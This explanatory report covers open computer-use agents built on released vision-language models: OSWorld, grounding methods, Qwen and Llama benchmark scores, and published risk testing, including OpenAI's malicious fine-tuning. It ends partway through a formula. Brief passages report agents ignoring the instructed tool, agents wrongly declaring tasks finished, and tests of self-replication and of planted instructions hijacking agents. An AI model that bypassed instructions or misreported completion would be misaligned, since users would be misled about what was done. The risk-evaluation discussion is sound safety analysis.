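# Open computer-use agents built on released vision-language models

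## What a screen-operating agent is made of

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the same windows, buttons and menus a person uses. It takes in a picture of the screen and responds with mouse clicks, keystrokes and sometimes typed commands. Most such agents are built around a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images and text together and produces text. Given a screenshot of a spreadsheet, the model can describe the table and explain how to save it. To change the file, the model needs added software that turns its text into clicks, and often extra training as well.

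Several developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen family, publish vision-language models that anyone can download. University groups, start-ups and other companies build agents on these models. The released model underneath such an agent is its backbone, and an ability that somebody adds after release, by training or by software, is a retrofit. How close retrofits bring a released model to operating real software on its own matters for safety because a developer tests the model before release, other people add abilities afterwards, and nobody can take the release back.

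### Released weights

A model's weights are the parameters that determine how it generates its outputs (Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*). In practice they are a very large file of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Calling these releases "open source" usually overstates their openness, because most of them leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can modify the finished one. Fine-tuning, which is continued training on new examples, shifts the numbers a little at a time, and the original developer has no say in which examples people use. The practical limits are money and skill, since the largest models need substantial computing power even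 to run.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why open-weight models are hard to recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran on its own machines. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. It can't withdraw that model in the same way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which is a real obstacle for casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copies on other sites and private disks remain. Developers also can't force users to switch to a repaired version or see what they do with the model.

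The same freedom also has valuable uses. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model. Tse and colleagues note that users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, which matters for an agent that sees every window its user has open.

### The loop, on one small task

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely used test of computer-use agents, formally describes the agent's work. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, typically the user's instruction and a screenshot, and produces an action $a_t$. The action moves the computer from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The loop runs until the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or until it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. This is a partially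 observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because a screenshot omits hidden windows, the other sheets of a workbook and the contents of the disk.

Most agents also write out some reasoning before each action. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, credits an earlier method, ReAct, with establishing this cycle of thought, action and observation.

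Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives exporting a CSV file from a spreadsheet as an example of what OSWorld tests. (CSV is a plain-text format for tables, with commas between the values.) Suppose that a workbook called budget.xlsx is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and that the user asks for a CSV copy. A run might go like this, with invented coordinates and OSWorld's own syntax for the actions:

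| Step | Screenshot | Reasoning | Action string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calc, with budget.xlsx in front | "Save As" leads to the other file formats | hotkey('ctrl', 'shift', 's') |
| 2 | A save dialog with a list of file types | The type must change from Excel to Text CSV | click(1130, 842) |
| 3 | The list, now open | Text CSV is near the middle | click(1098, 655) |
| 4 | The dialog, with Text CSV as the type | The settings are right, so save | click(1290, 890) |
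| 5 | A box offering the old format or CSV | The user wants CSV | click(1012, 590) |
| 6 | Options for separators and character set | The defaults will do | press('enter') |
| 7 | Calc again, with budget.csv in the title bar | The export has worked | DONE |

The model produces only the text in the last two columns. The harness, the software around the model, handles everything else. It takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the instruction and some recent history, extracts the action string from the reply, runs it, and takes another screenshot. In OSWorld, actions run through pyautogui, a Python library that simulates mouse and keyboard input. The recorded sequence of screens, reasoning and actions is called a trajectory.

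DONE in the last row is only the model's judgement, and it can be wrong. LibreOffice's help page *Opening and Saving Text CSV Files* warns that a CSV export saves only the data on the current sheet and discards everything else, including formulae and formatting. If the user wanted four sheets exported, the run above fails even though it looks perfect. Exporting every sheet by mouse can also be tedious. A user on LibreOffice's bug tracker complained of having to export a workbook's sheets one at a time and gave the example of 140 sheets, which would take nearly a thousand actions at seven per sheet.

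An agent's action space is the set of operations it may output. OSWorld's includes mouse and keyboard operations, along with WAIT, FAIL and DONE. Other agents work through a command line, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats agents that combine several such environments as a separate type. An action space with hybrid actions mixes GUI operations with shell commands or code. In the example, a single command (`soffice --headless --convert-to csv budget.xlsx`) replaces the six actions in the table. An agent can also use a command to bypass the user's instructions. Xie and colleagues watched an agent cut a video clip with a command-line tool, although its instructions were to use the image editor GIMP.

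### Four skills, and two ways to add them

In a recorded LibreOffice run from *ComputerSD* (2026), one of the model's actions begins, "Click the 'Load/Save' category in the left navigation tree". For a model, turning such a description into the right place on the screen is a separate skill, called grounding. It requires precision, because a button 80 pixels wide and 30 high covers roughly a tenth of one percent of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen.

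Planning is knowing to look for the Load/Save category. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that had to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, did not know which menu held the control, and tried menus at random until its steps ran out. More accurate clicks would not have helped it. Inaccurate clicks were a far more common problem in their experiments, occurring in more than 75% of the 550 failed runs they examined. Many of these clicks appeared beneath comments that laid out a detailed and correct plan. The models dated from early 2024, so the proportion is out of date, but it explains why builders began to divide the work. In a composite agent, a planner decides what to do next and a separate grounding model finds where to click. According to the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, composite agents commonly pair a planner from OpenAI's GPT family with a more specialised grounding model.

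The agent also needs a memory, because the model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its input. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, that was the last three observations and actions. Longer histories, which they tried on a tenth of the tasks, helped when they included text descriptions of the screen but made no difference when they consisted of screenshots alone. Two years later, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* found that most agents still take in one snapshot at a time and have no lasting visual memory. Such an agent could easily lose track of which sheets it had finished in the 140-sheet export.

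The agent also has to check the result of its actions. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a run can go wrong. In a stall, the agent repeats actions that change nothing. In "silent semantic drift", it keeps taking steps that look sensible after it has strayed from the user's goal, for example onto the wrong page or into the wrong setting. Stalls are visible in the number of steps. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.5 times as many steps in failed runs as in successful ones. Drift is harder to spot, and a sizeable share of the failed runs in the paper's data ended with the model declaring the task finished.

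Builders can add a missing skill through further training or through the harness. Training the model, for instance to imitate recorded trajectories, changes its weights, so anyone who downloads the new weights also gets the skill. A harness leaves the weights unchanged and surrounds the model with aids such as notes that persist between steps, a shell, or a second model that checks its work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, pairs a server that carries out clicks, typing and dragging with a separate role that runs shell commands on the same machine.

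Wei and colleagues built a harness to address the two failures they had described. A small model acts by default, while two lightweight classifiers monitor its recent reasoning and actions. When one detects a stall, a stronger model takes over. When the other detects that the agent has passed a milestone, a stronger model checks the screen against the user's request. Success rates were comparable to those from using the large model throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost, and the large model needed no retraining. However, one of the stronger models was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. Scores from that pairing partly reflect Claude's performance, and the same caution applies to any open agent that uses a closed model as its planner.

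### Reading pixels or reading a list

Besides using screenshots, an agent can read the operating system's accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls on screen with their names, positions and sizes. The tree exists chiefly so that screen readers can describe the controls to blind users. An agent that reads it can find the Save button by looking up the entry called "Save" and its coordinates, without having to recognise the button by its appearance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the choice of input determines what an agent can know and what it can verify. The CSV example supports this, because a tree could give the selected file type as text, while a model using a screenshot must read it from a few dozen pixels.

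In 2024 the accessibility tree helped some models a lot. OpenAI's closed GPT-4V completed 5.26% of OSWorld's tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% from screenshots with the tree. Google's Gemini Pro Vision, also closed, did worse with the tree, dropping from 5.80% to 3.48%. Models were weak on screenshots alone partly because most agents' image-processing components had been trained on general pictures. *OS Agents* (2025) notes that this training leaves them less sensitive to the elements of an interface.

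The tree also has drawbacks. In raw form it can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Xie and colleagues had to cut it to a few attributes per control and still needed room for 6,000 tokens to fit about 90% of the screens they sampled. Some programs support the tree poorly, and an agent that watches a machine from outside cannot obtain it at all. Xie and colleagues concluded that screenshots alone should win in the long run because they work wherever there is a screen, even though they were the weakest setting in the results. Relying on screenshots makes grounding the first skill to train.

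### How OSWorld works

An OSWorld task begins in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which the testers can reset to a saved state after every run. A setup file opens the right programs and documents. The agent then receives a one- or two-sentence instruction and works until it stops or reaches its step limit, which was 15 actions in the original experiments. A script then inspects the state of the machine. In one example from OSWorld's documentation, the user wants the current web page saved as a PDF on the desktop with no margins, and the script compares the agent's file with a reference PDF of the same page. OSWorld has a similar function for CSV files. The score depends only on the final state, not on how the agent reached it. In 30 of the 369 tasks, the user asks for something impossible, and the correct response is FAIL.

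The benchmark has had three versions, the first released in April 2024. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains it, announced a revision in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The revision made more than 300 fixes to the existing tasks and their scripts, so scores from before and after July 2025 are not strictly comparable. Most evaluators run 361 of the tasks, because the other eight depend on Google Drive accounts and often fail to start. Scores also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. In XLANG Lab's reruns, OpenAI's closed o3 model scored from 9.1% to 23.0% under different step limits. XLANG Lab and its collaborators later released *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a separate set of 108 long workflows.

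Students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the original OSWorld tasks, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so a high score is no longer remarkable. It shows that an agent can finish short tasks that someone else has defined and set up.

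Operating real software autonomously would require much more. In one *OSWorld 2.0* workflow, an expense claim, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank's website, react to a message that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and ask the user about a discrepancy that can't be resolved from the files. Such work takes a person an hour or two. The agent must keep track of the user's constraints for hundreds of steps, notice when the situation has changed, and find and fix its own mistakes, without a person to close a stray window or point out that an export covered only one sheet. An open-weight agent would also have to do all this with models its operator can run, because a provider can switch off a closed model used for planning.

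## What was tested when the backbones were released

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a technical report, which covers training and benchmark scores, or a model card, a shorter document for users. For the backbones of open computer-use agents, these documents show what the model could do with a screen before anyone outside the company altered it. They also show whether the developer reported testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or for misuse of the model as an agent.

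The backbones that matter most here are Alibaba's Qwen-VL, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Anyone can download the weights for all six. Between August 2023 and February 2026, the Qwen family went from having no reported GUI test to completing more than 60% of OSWorld's short desktop tasks, while Alibaba's published risk testing barely changed.

### From photographs to desktops

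The earliest of these models could already locate objects, but its developers tested that skill on photographs. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 89.4% on the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test in which the model must draw a box around each object described in an everyday picture. The paper reports no test on screenshots. The model would probably have done badly on one, because it resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels. A button 80 pixels wide and 30 high on a 1920 by 1080 screen would have shrunk to about 19 by 12.

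Two other open-weight families, CogVLM (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University) and InternVL (Shanghai AI Laboratory), were about as good with photographs. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists 92.8% on the same test for CogVLM and 92.2% for the largest InternVL2 model. These scores are also a poor guide to how well the models handle buttons and menus.

Qwen2-VL dropped the fixed image size, so screenshots could keep their detail. Wang and colleagues also trained it to output phone actions, such as a tap at given coordinates or a return to the home screen. They wrote that the model could be connected to phones and robots, "enabling autonomous operation based on visual inputs and text instructions". They tested phone use on AITZ, a collection of recorded phone tasks. The model proposes an action at each step, and the score is how often that action matches the recording. The largest version,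 with 72 billion parameters, chose the right type of action 89.6% of the time. It also got the details right, such as where to tap or what to type, 72.1% of the time, compared with 35.3% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

A score of 72.1% per step is far below what a working agent needs. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, an agent would complete ten steps in a row only about 4% of the time ($0.721^{10} \approx 0.04$). This estimate is crude, because a live agent can recover from a wrong tap and a test against recorded actions may count a harmless alternative as an error. But the model also scored low in live testing. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 72-billion-parameter model at 2.42% on OSWorld, or about nine tasks out of 369.

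Qwen2.5-VL was the first model in its family whose report included live desktop tasks. The 72-billion-parameter version completed 8.83% of OSWorld, against 14.9% for Anthropic's closed Claude. Its grounding had improved far more than its desktop score. On ScreenSpot Pro, which asks a model to find small targets in screenshots of professional software, it scored 43.6%, up from 1.6% for Qwen2-VL. The report's results on Android Control, which tests a model on recorded phone tasks, help explain the difference. Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.7% when given an instruction for each step and 67.4% when given only the overall goal, so it could usually carry out a planned step but was less reliable when it had to work out the step itself.

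In the same results table, Aguvis-72B, an open-weight retrofit of Qwen2-VL by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Salesforce, scored 10.26% on OSWorld, about four times its backbone's 2.42%. Any risk assessment that relied on the backbone's score would have been out of date within months.

Alibaba built much more of the agent into its next generation of backbones. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes training on desktop, mobile and web interfaces, including recorded multi-step tasks. Alibaba released six sizes, each in a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering and an "instruct" version that answers directly.

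| Qwen3-VL size (parameters) | ScreenSpot Pro: thinking | ScreenSpot Pro: instruct | OSWorld: thinking | OSWorld: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 32.2 | 48.5 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 billion | 49.2 | 59.5 | 31.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 billion | 46.6 | 54.6 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 57.3 | 60.5 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| 32 billion | 57.1 | 57.9 | 41.0 | 32.6 |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | 61.8 | 62.0 | 38.1 | 31.6 |

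Even the smallest model scored about twice what the largest Qwen2.5-VL had scored nine months earlier, although the July 2025 repairs to OSWorld may account for part of the gain. At every size, the instruct version was better at grounding (finding the target on screen) than the thinking version, but it never completed more desktop tasks. The 32-billion-parameter thinking model beat the instruct version by more than eight points on OSWorld despite being slightly worse at grounding. In Xie and colleagues' 2024 experiments, inaccurate clicks were the most common failure. By late 2025, deciding what to do seems to have become a larger part of the problem, at least for some of these models.

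The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* calls the models' planning and decision-making "exceptionally strong". That description is too strong for a best score of 41%, given that students new to the software had completed 72% of the original tasks. The report's section on agents also leaves out the step budget.

Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud lists its 397-billion-parameter flagship at 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 38.1% for Qwen3-VL. The flagship's other screen scores rose only a little, from 62.0% to 65.6% on ScreenSpot Pro and from 63.7% to 66.8% on AndroidWorld, a set of live tasks on a simulated phone. The model card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B* page lists three mid-sized models at between 54.5% and 58.0% on OSWorld-Verified, all well above the Qwen3-VL flagship, though they are much smaller.

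Each agent's starting point therefore has to be taken from its own backbone. If an agent built on Qwen2-VL completes 20% of OSWorld, nearly all of that comes from the retrofit. The retrofit contributes very little when an agent built on the Qwen3.5 flagship completes 65%, because that model could already operate a desktop when the builders downloaded it.

### Risk tests in the Qwen releases

None of the technical reports for Qwen-VL, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL describes a test for cyber, biological or autonomous capability, or describes what happens when a user tells the model to do something harmful with a phone or a computer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* has a section on "alignment", a word safety researchers use for whether a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend. That section covers three benchmarks. One checks whether the model describes things that are not in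 the image, and the other two test conversation and the following of complicated instructions. None of them tests whether the model refuses a harmful instruction, such as one to empty somebody's bank account.

For both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, Alibaba discarded training examples that could lead to harmful output. Without a test afterwards, outsiders can't tell how much difference this filtering made. It also gives little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model on such examples.

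Alibaba published no risk assessment of Qwen3-VL but may have made one privately. Companies often keep internal tests private. China has also required security assessments since August 2023 from providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and providers do not normally publish them. Those assessments cover services that the provider runs, though, and other people run open-weight models on their own machines. Either way, someone who retrofits Qwen3-VL has no published risk result to compare the altered model against.

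### What Meta tested, and on which model

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024, in versions with 11 and 90 billion parameters. It published scores for questions about photographs, charts, documents and diagrams, but none for operating a GUI. It published much more about risk, but most of that testing involved earlier, text-only models. Llama 3.2 Vision adds image input to the text-only Llama 3.1, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 90b vision instruct* page. Meta said in *Connect 2024* (2024), its account of the launch, that the release had the same foundation as Llama 3.1, including its "multilayered safety approach".

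Meta described its tests of Llama 3 in a July 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Two were uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something harmful compared with the internet alone. In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama with tools for web search, document retrieval and running code. Experts who assessed the plans found no significant uplift from the model.

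For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Neither group did significantly better with the model. A study with 31 people per group can miss a modest effect, and the participants had little time to learn to use the model well.

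A third test did cover autonomous operation in a narrow form. Meta gave the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models a Linux machine and had them attack another virtual machine with known vulnerabilities, running commands and reading the output without human help. The exercise followed the stages of a ransomware attack. The models were good at scanning the network for services and open ports, and moderately good at spotting weaknesses. They never broke in, so they also failed at the later stages.

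This test comes closer to testing agent risk than any other in the backbone releases, but it leaves most of that risk untested. The models worked through a command line without seeing a screen, attacked a single target, and did not have to obtain money, accounts or computing power. For the vision models, Meta reported some additional targeted evaluations and judged it unlikely that image understanding had increased their scientific capability beyond Llama 3.1's. Those evaluations addressed the weapons risk, but not what vision might add to an agent. That may well be the larger change, since a model that can read a screen can use software that has no command line.

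### How OpenAI tested an altered model

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are text-only, so they can't serve as the backbone of an agent that works from screenshots. They are still a useful contrast because OpenAI tested what others might turn its model into. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways others could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning.

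OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the paper on this work, calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI never released these altered versions.

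Malicious fine-tuning raised the model's performance, especially in biology, but on average it stayed below that of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High", the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. In most of the biological evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any malicious training. OpenAI was reassured that the release would not advance the frontier very much, though the same result is a reason for concern about the open models that were already available.

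OpenAI evaluated its own release, although it asked outside experts to comment on the method and published which recommendations it had followed and rejected. Its framework also tracks a third category, AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI tested the model on fixing software bugs and reproducing AI research papers. It did not run malicious fine-tuning for that category, so it used only the ordinary test for the tasks closest to sustained independent operation.

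To run an equivalent test on a vision-language backbone, the developer would fine-tune the model on harmful computer tasks, give it a good harness and a live desktop, and measure how well it performed them. None of the developers in the table below reported doing this. "None reported" in the last column refers only to published release documents, and the companies may have run tests privately.

| Model and developer | Date | GUI or agent ability reported | Risk tests reported |
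|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, Alibaba | August 2023 | No GUI test; finds objects in photographs | None reported |
| Qwen2-VL, Alibaba | September 2024 | Recorded phone tasks (AITZ): 72.1% exact match | None reported |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta | September 2024 | No GUI test | Weapons uplift, cyber uplift and automated ransomware attack, all on text-only Llama 3.1; extra evaluations of scientific capability with images |
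| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Alibaba | February 2025 | OSWorld 8.83%; AndroidWorld 35%; ScreenSpot Pro 43.6% | None reported; harmful training data filtered |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI (text-only) | August 2025 | No GUI test; web browsing, Python and other tools | Biological, chemical and cyber capability, before and after malicious fine-tuning; AI self-improvement without it |
| Qwen3-VL 235B thinking, Alibaba | November 2025 | OSWorld 38.1%; AndroidWorld 62.0%; ScreenSpot Pro 61.8% | None reported; harmful training data filtered |
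| Qwen3.5 397B, Alibaba | February 2026 | OSWorld-Verified 62.2%; AndroidWorld 66.8%; ScreenSpot Pro 65.6% | Security of the code it writes |

### After release

Outside evaluators can run the missing tests on any open-weight model without asking permission, but some of the best-known work has focused on text models. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for self-replication. These are the text-only relatives of the largest Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL models, so the results are indirect evidence about the backbones. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested text-only open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured the models' cyber skills and how easily planted instructions could hijack agents built on them, with gpt-oss as one of the comparisons.

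Qwen3.5's release documents show little sign of catching up on risk testing. Alibaba (2026) presented the model as part of its push into agentic AI and documented its abilities as an agent more fully than before. The score table on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* page includes 52.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, which matters for agents with hybrid actions. The entry closest to a risk test is SecCodeBench, where the model scored 68.3%. That benchmark checks whether the code a model writes is secure, but does not measure how well the model could attack someone else's code.

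## Teaching a released model to find things on a screen

Alibaba's Qwen-VL, released in 2023, could locate described objects in photographs with close to 90% accuracy. When Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on screenshots in *SeeClick*, it found the right button, link or icon 5.2% of the time. Locating items on a screen, called grounding, was therefore the first skill builders tried to improve. By late 2026, the best open-weight models found more than 95% of targets in everyday software and about 80% in professional software.

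In the usual test, the model receives a screenshot and a description, such as "the Save button", and must return a point. The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the button.

### Numbers, boxes and heat maps

A vision-language model produces text, so the simplest approach is to have it write the target's coordinates. One of SeeClick's training examples pairs a phone screenshot and a request to view an album with the answer "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across and 40% of the way down. Training raises the probability of those characters, as it would for any other text. Other systems write whole numbers on a fixed grid, or the four edges of a box. CogAgent, an early agent from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, writes boxes with each edge between 000 and 999 (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *CogAgent*).

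On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one unit of a 0-to-1000 grid covers 3.84 pixels, so a toolbar icon 16 pixels wide spans about four units. If the model is off by three units horizontally, the click lands 11.5 pixels from the icon's centre, 3.5 pixels outside its edge and quite possibly on its neighbour. With the same error, a click aimed at the centre of a 100-pixel-wide button would still hit it. The grid is fine enough, since rounding to the nearest unit moves a click by less than two pixels. The hard part is getting a model to write coordinates accurate to a fraction of a percent of the screen's width.

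*GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper from Microsoft and two universities, gives several reasons why writing click positions as text works poorly. Nothing in the format ties a string of digits to a place in the image, so the model has to learn the connection from examples. (The numbers 499 and 500 are neighbours on the screen but have no digit in common.) Training on a single point also penalises clicks elsewhere on the same button, even though they would work. Finally, the coordinates have to be more precise than the model's representation of the screenshot, which is divided into patches, often 28 pixels square, with one visual token for each.

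Training a model to write a box instead of a point shows it the target's full extent, but it still has to write the location as numbers. The Microsoft team trained Qwen2-VL-7B both ways on the same data. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on professional software, the version that wrote boxes scored 13.8%, slightly below the 15.6% for the version that wrote points.

GUI-Actor, the team's own open-weight retrofit of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, does without coordinates. Where the numbers would go, the model outputs a special token. A small added network turns that token's internal state into a vector $z$ and each of the $M$ image patches into a vector $z_i$, and then compares them:

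$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(z^\top z_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights $a_i$ add up to one and form a heat map over the screen. During training, the patches that overlap the target's box share the desired weight equally, and all other patches get none. If a button covers six patches, each should receive a sixth, so training doesn't penalise the model for spreading weight across the whole button instead of concentrating it at the exact centre.

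GUI-Actor scored 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, using the same data and backbone as two text versions. The comparison probably overstates GUI-Actor's advantage, because the text versions were Microsoft's re-runs of Aguvis-7B, and the original Aguvis-7B scored 22.9%. On ScreenSpot, an easier test with larger targets, GUI-Actor led the better text version by only 3.2 points, 88.3% to 85.1%.

A heat map also gives several distinct candidate locations at once. When the Microsoft team asked a text model for repeated answers, it tended to shift the same point by a thousandth. To choose among GUI-Actor's candidates, the team fine-tuned ByteDance's open-weight UI-TARS-2B as a second small model, the verifier. It receives the screenshot with a red circle around a candidate and judges whether that location fits the instruction. Adding the verifier raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 44.2%.

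In another experiment the team froze every weight in the backbone and trained only the added parts, about 103 million parameters. Qwen2-VL-7B on its own scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. It scored 22.9% with the added parts and 35.8% when the verifier was also used. The released model could evidently recognise much of what was on the screen but had no reliable way to point at it, so the 1.6% score greatly understated its potential.

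Heat maps have their own resolution problem. A 28-pixel patch is wider than a 16-pixel icon, so a click in the right patch can still miss. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) therefore trains a model to mark all the pixels where a click would work. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first picks a patch and then a pixel inside it.

Text coordinates have still performed well. Tian and colleagues ran many of these models on their own machines. UI-Venus-2-9B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, writes its answer as text and scored 72.04% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the same as the largest PixelOne. Seg2Click-9B scored 55.34%. The models were trained on different data, so this isn't a clean test of output formats, but it does show that text coordinates can work on small targets.

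The clearer difference is speed. Generating text takes one run of the language model per token, so UI-Venus-2 averaged 10.7 runs per target, while PixelOne needed one. PixelOne took 0.43 seconds per click and UI-Venus-2 took 0.58. That difference adds up over several hundred clicks but won't determine whether the agent succeeds.

### The first grounding models

CogAgent came first, in December 2023. It was built on CogVLM-17B, which accepted images of at most 490 by 490 pixels, too small for the text on a web page to be legible. Simply enlarging the input would have required a lot of computation. An image of 1120 by 1120 pixels, cut into 14-pixel patches, makes 6,400 tokens. The model's self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

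Hong and colleagues kept the main input at 224 by 224 pixels, or 256 tokens, and added a second, much smaller image encoder for the large version. Each layer of the language model can look up details in the large image, but the 6,400 tokens never have to be compared with one another there. For an input with $L$ text tokens, the paper puts the saving in attention cost at no less than

$$\frac{6400+L}{256+L}$$

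which is about fourteen times for 200 text tokens.

For training data, Hong and colleagues took screenshots of 400,000 web pages and recorded where the browser had drawn each element. They used these to make 140 million question-and-answer pairs, whose answers were either an element's location or the code behind a given region. The model had 18 billion parameters, and its weights are public.

SeeClick, from Nanjing University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, followed in January 2024. It started from Qwen-VL, kept the 448 by 448 pixel input, and relied on better data. Cheng and colleagues collected about 300,000 web pages and extracted elements that had either visible text or a title that appears when the mouse hovers over them. The hover titles supplied descriptions for icons that have no text. They also added phone screens, along with some general image conversations to preserve Qwen-VL's other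 skills, bringing the set to about a million examples.

No realistic test covered phones, desktops and the web, so Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot, with more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions. SeeClick scored 53.4%, compared with 47.4% for CogAgent and 16.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4V. It was much better at finding text than icons, locating 72.2% of text targets and 30.0% of icons on desktop screens. SeeClick's weights are also public.

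Most of this data came from web pages, which are easy to collect. In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also collected data from desktops and phones. Their software read the position and name of every control from the accessibility tree, clicked something, and recorded the next screen. They ran it on an Android emulator, on OSWorld's Linux machine, and on physical Windows and Mac computers. The resulting dataset has 2.3 million screenshots with more than 13 million elements, though only 54,000 of the screenshots show a desktop.

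Wu and colleagues trained two backbones on this collection and released the weights. On ScreenSpot, InternVL-2-4B, which had not been trained on GUI data before, rose from 4.3% to 70.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 42.9% to 82.5%. The gain for Qwen2-VL-7B is less certain, because *GUI-Actor* reports 55.3% on the same test for that backbone before fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on web pages did poorly on desktop and phone screens, so even a small share of desktop data was worth collecting.

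*ShowUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, November 2024), a project of the National University of Singapore and Microsoft, by contrast used a small model and little data. The team trained Qwen2-VL-2B on 256,000 examples. They left out plain text from web pages, about 40% of the elements, because the model could already read. For desktops, they took 2,000 labelled elements and had GPT-4o write new descriptions of each by its appearance, position and purpose.

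ShowUI also takes advantage of the blank space in screenshots. A program groups neighbouring patches that have nearly the same colour. This reduces 1,296 patches to 291 groups on a Google search page, but only to 986 on a page full of text. Lin and colleagues first considered merging each group into a single token, but that loses the position information needed for grounding. Instead, they randomly skip some of the patches in each group during training and keep the original positions of the rest. This removed a third of the visual tokens and made training 1.4 times faster. The model, also open-weight, scored 75.1% on ScreenSpot.

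### Rewarding clicks that land

All four of these systems learned by imitation, from examples labelled with the correct answer. In *GTA1*, a Salesforce project, Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) argued that this sets the wrong goal, because it trains the model to aim for the centre of a button when a click anywhere on the button would work. They used reinforcement learning instead.

For each screenshot and description, the model produces $N$ answers, each a point $(x_n, y_n)$. The reward is 1 for a point inside the target's box $B$ and 0 for any other point:

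$$r_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (x_n, y_n) \in B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used it for mathematics. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, the advantage of answer $n$ is

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(r_m - \bar r)^2}}$$

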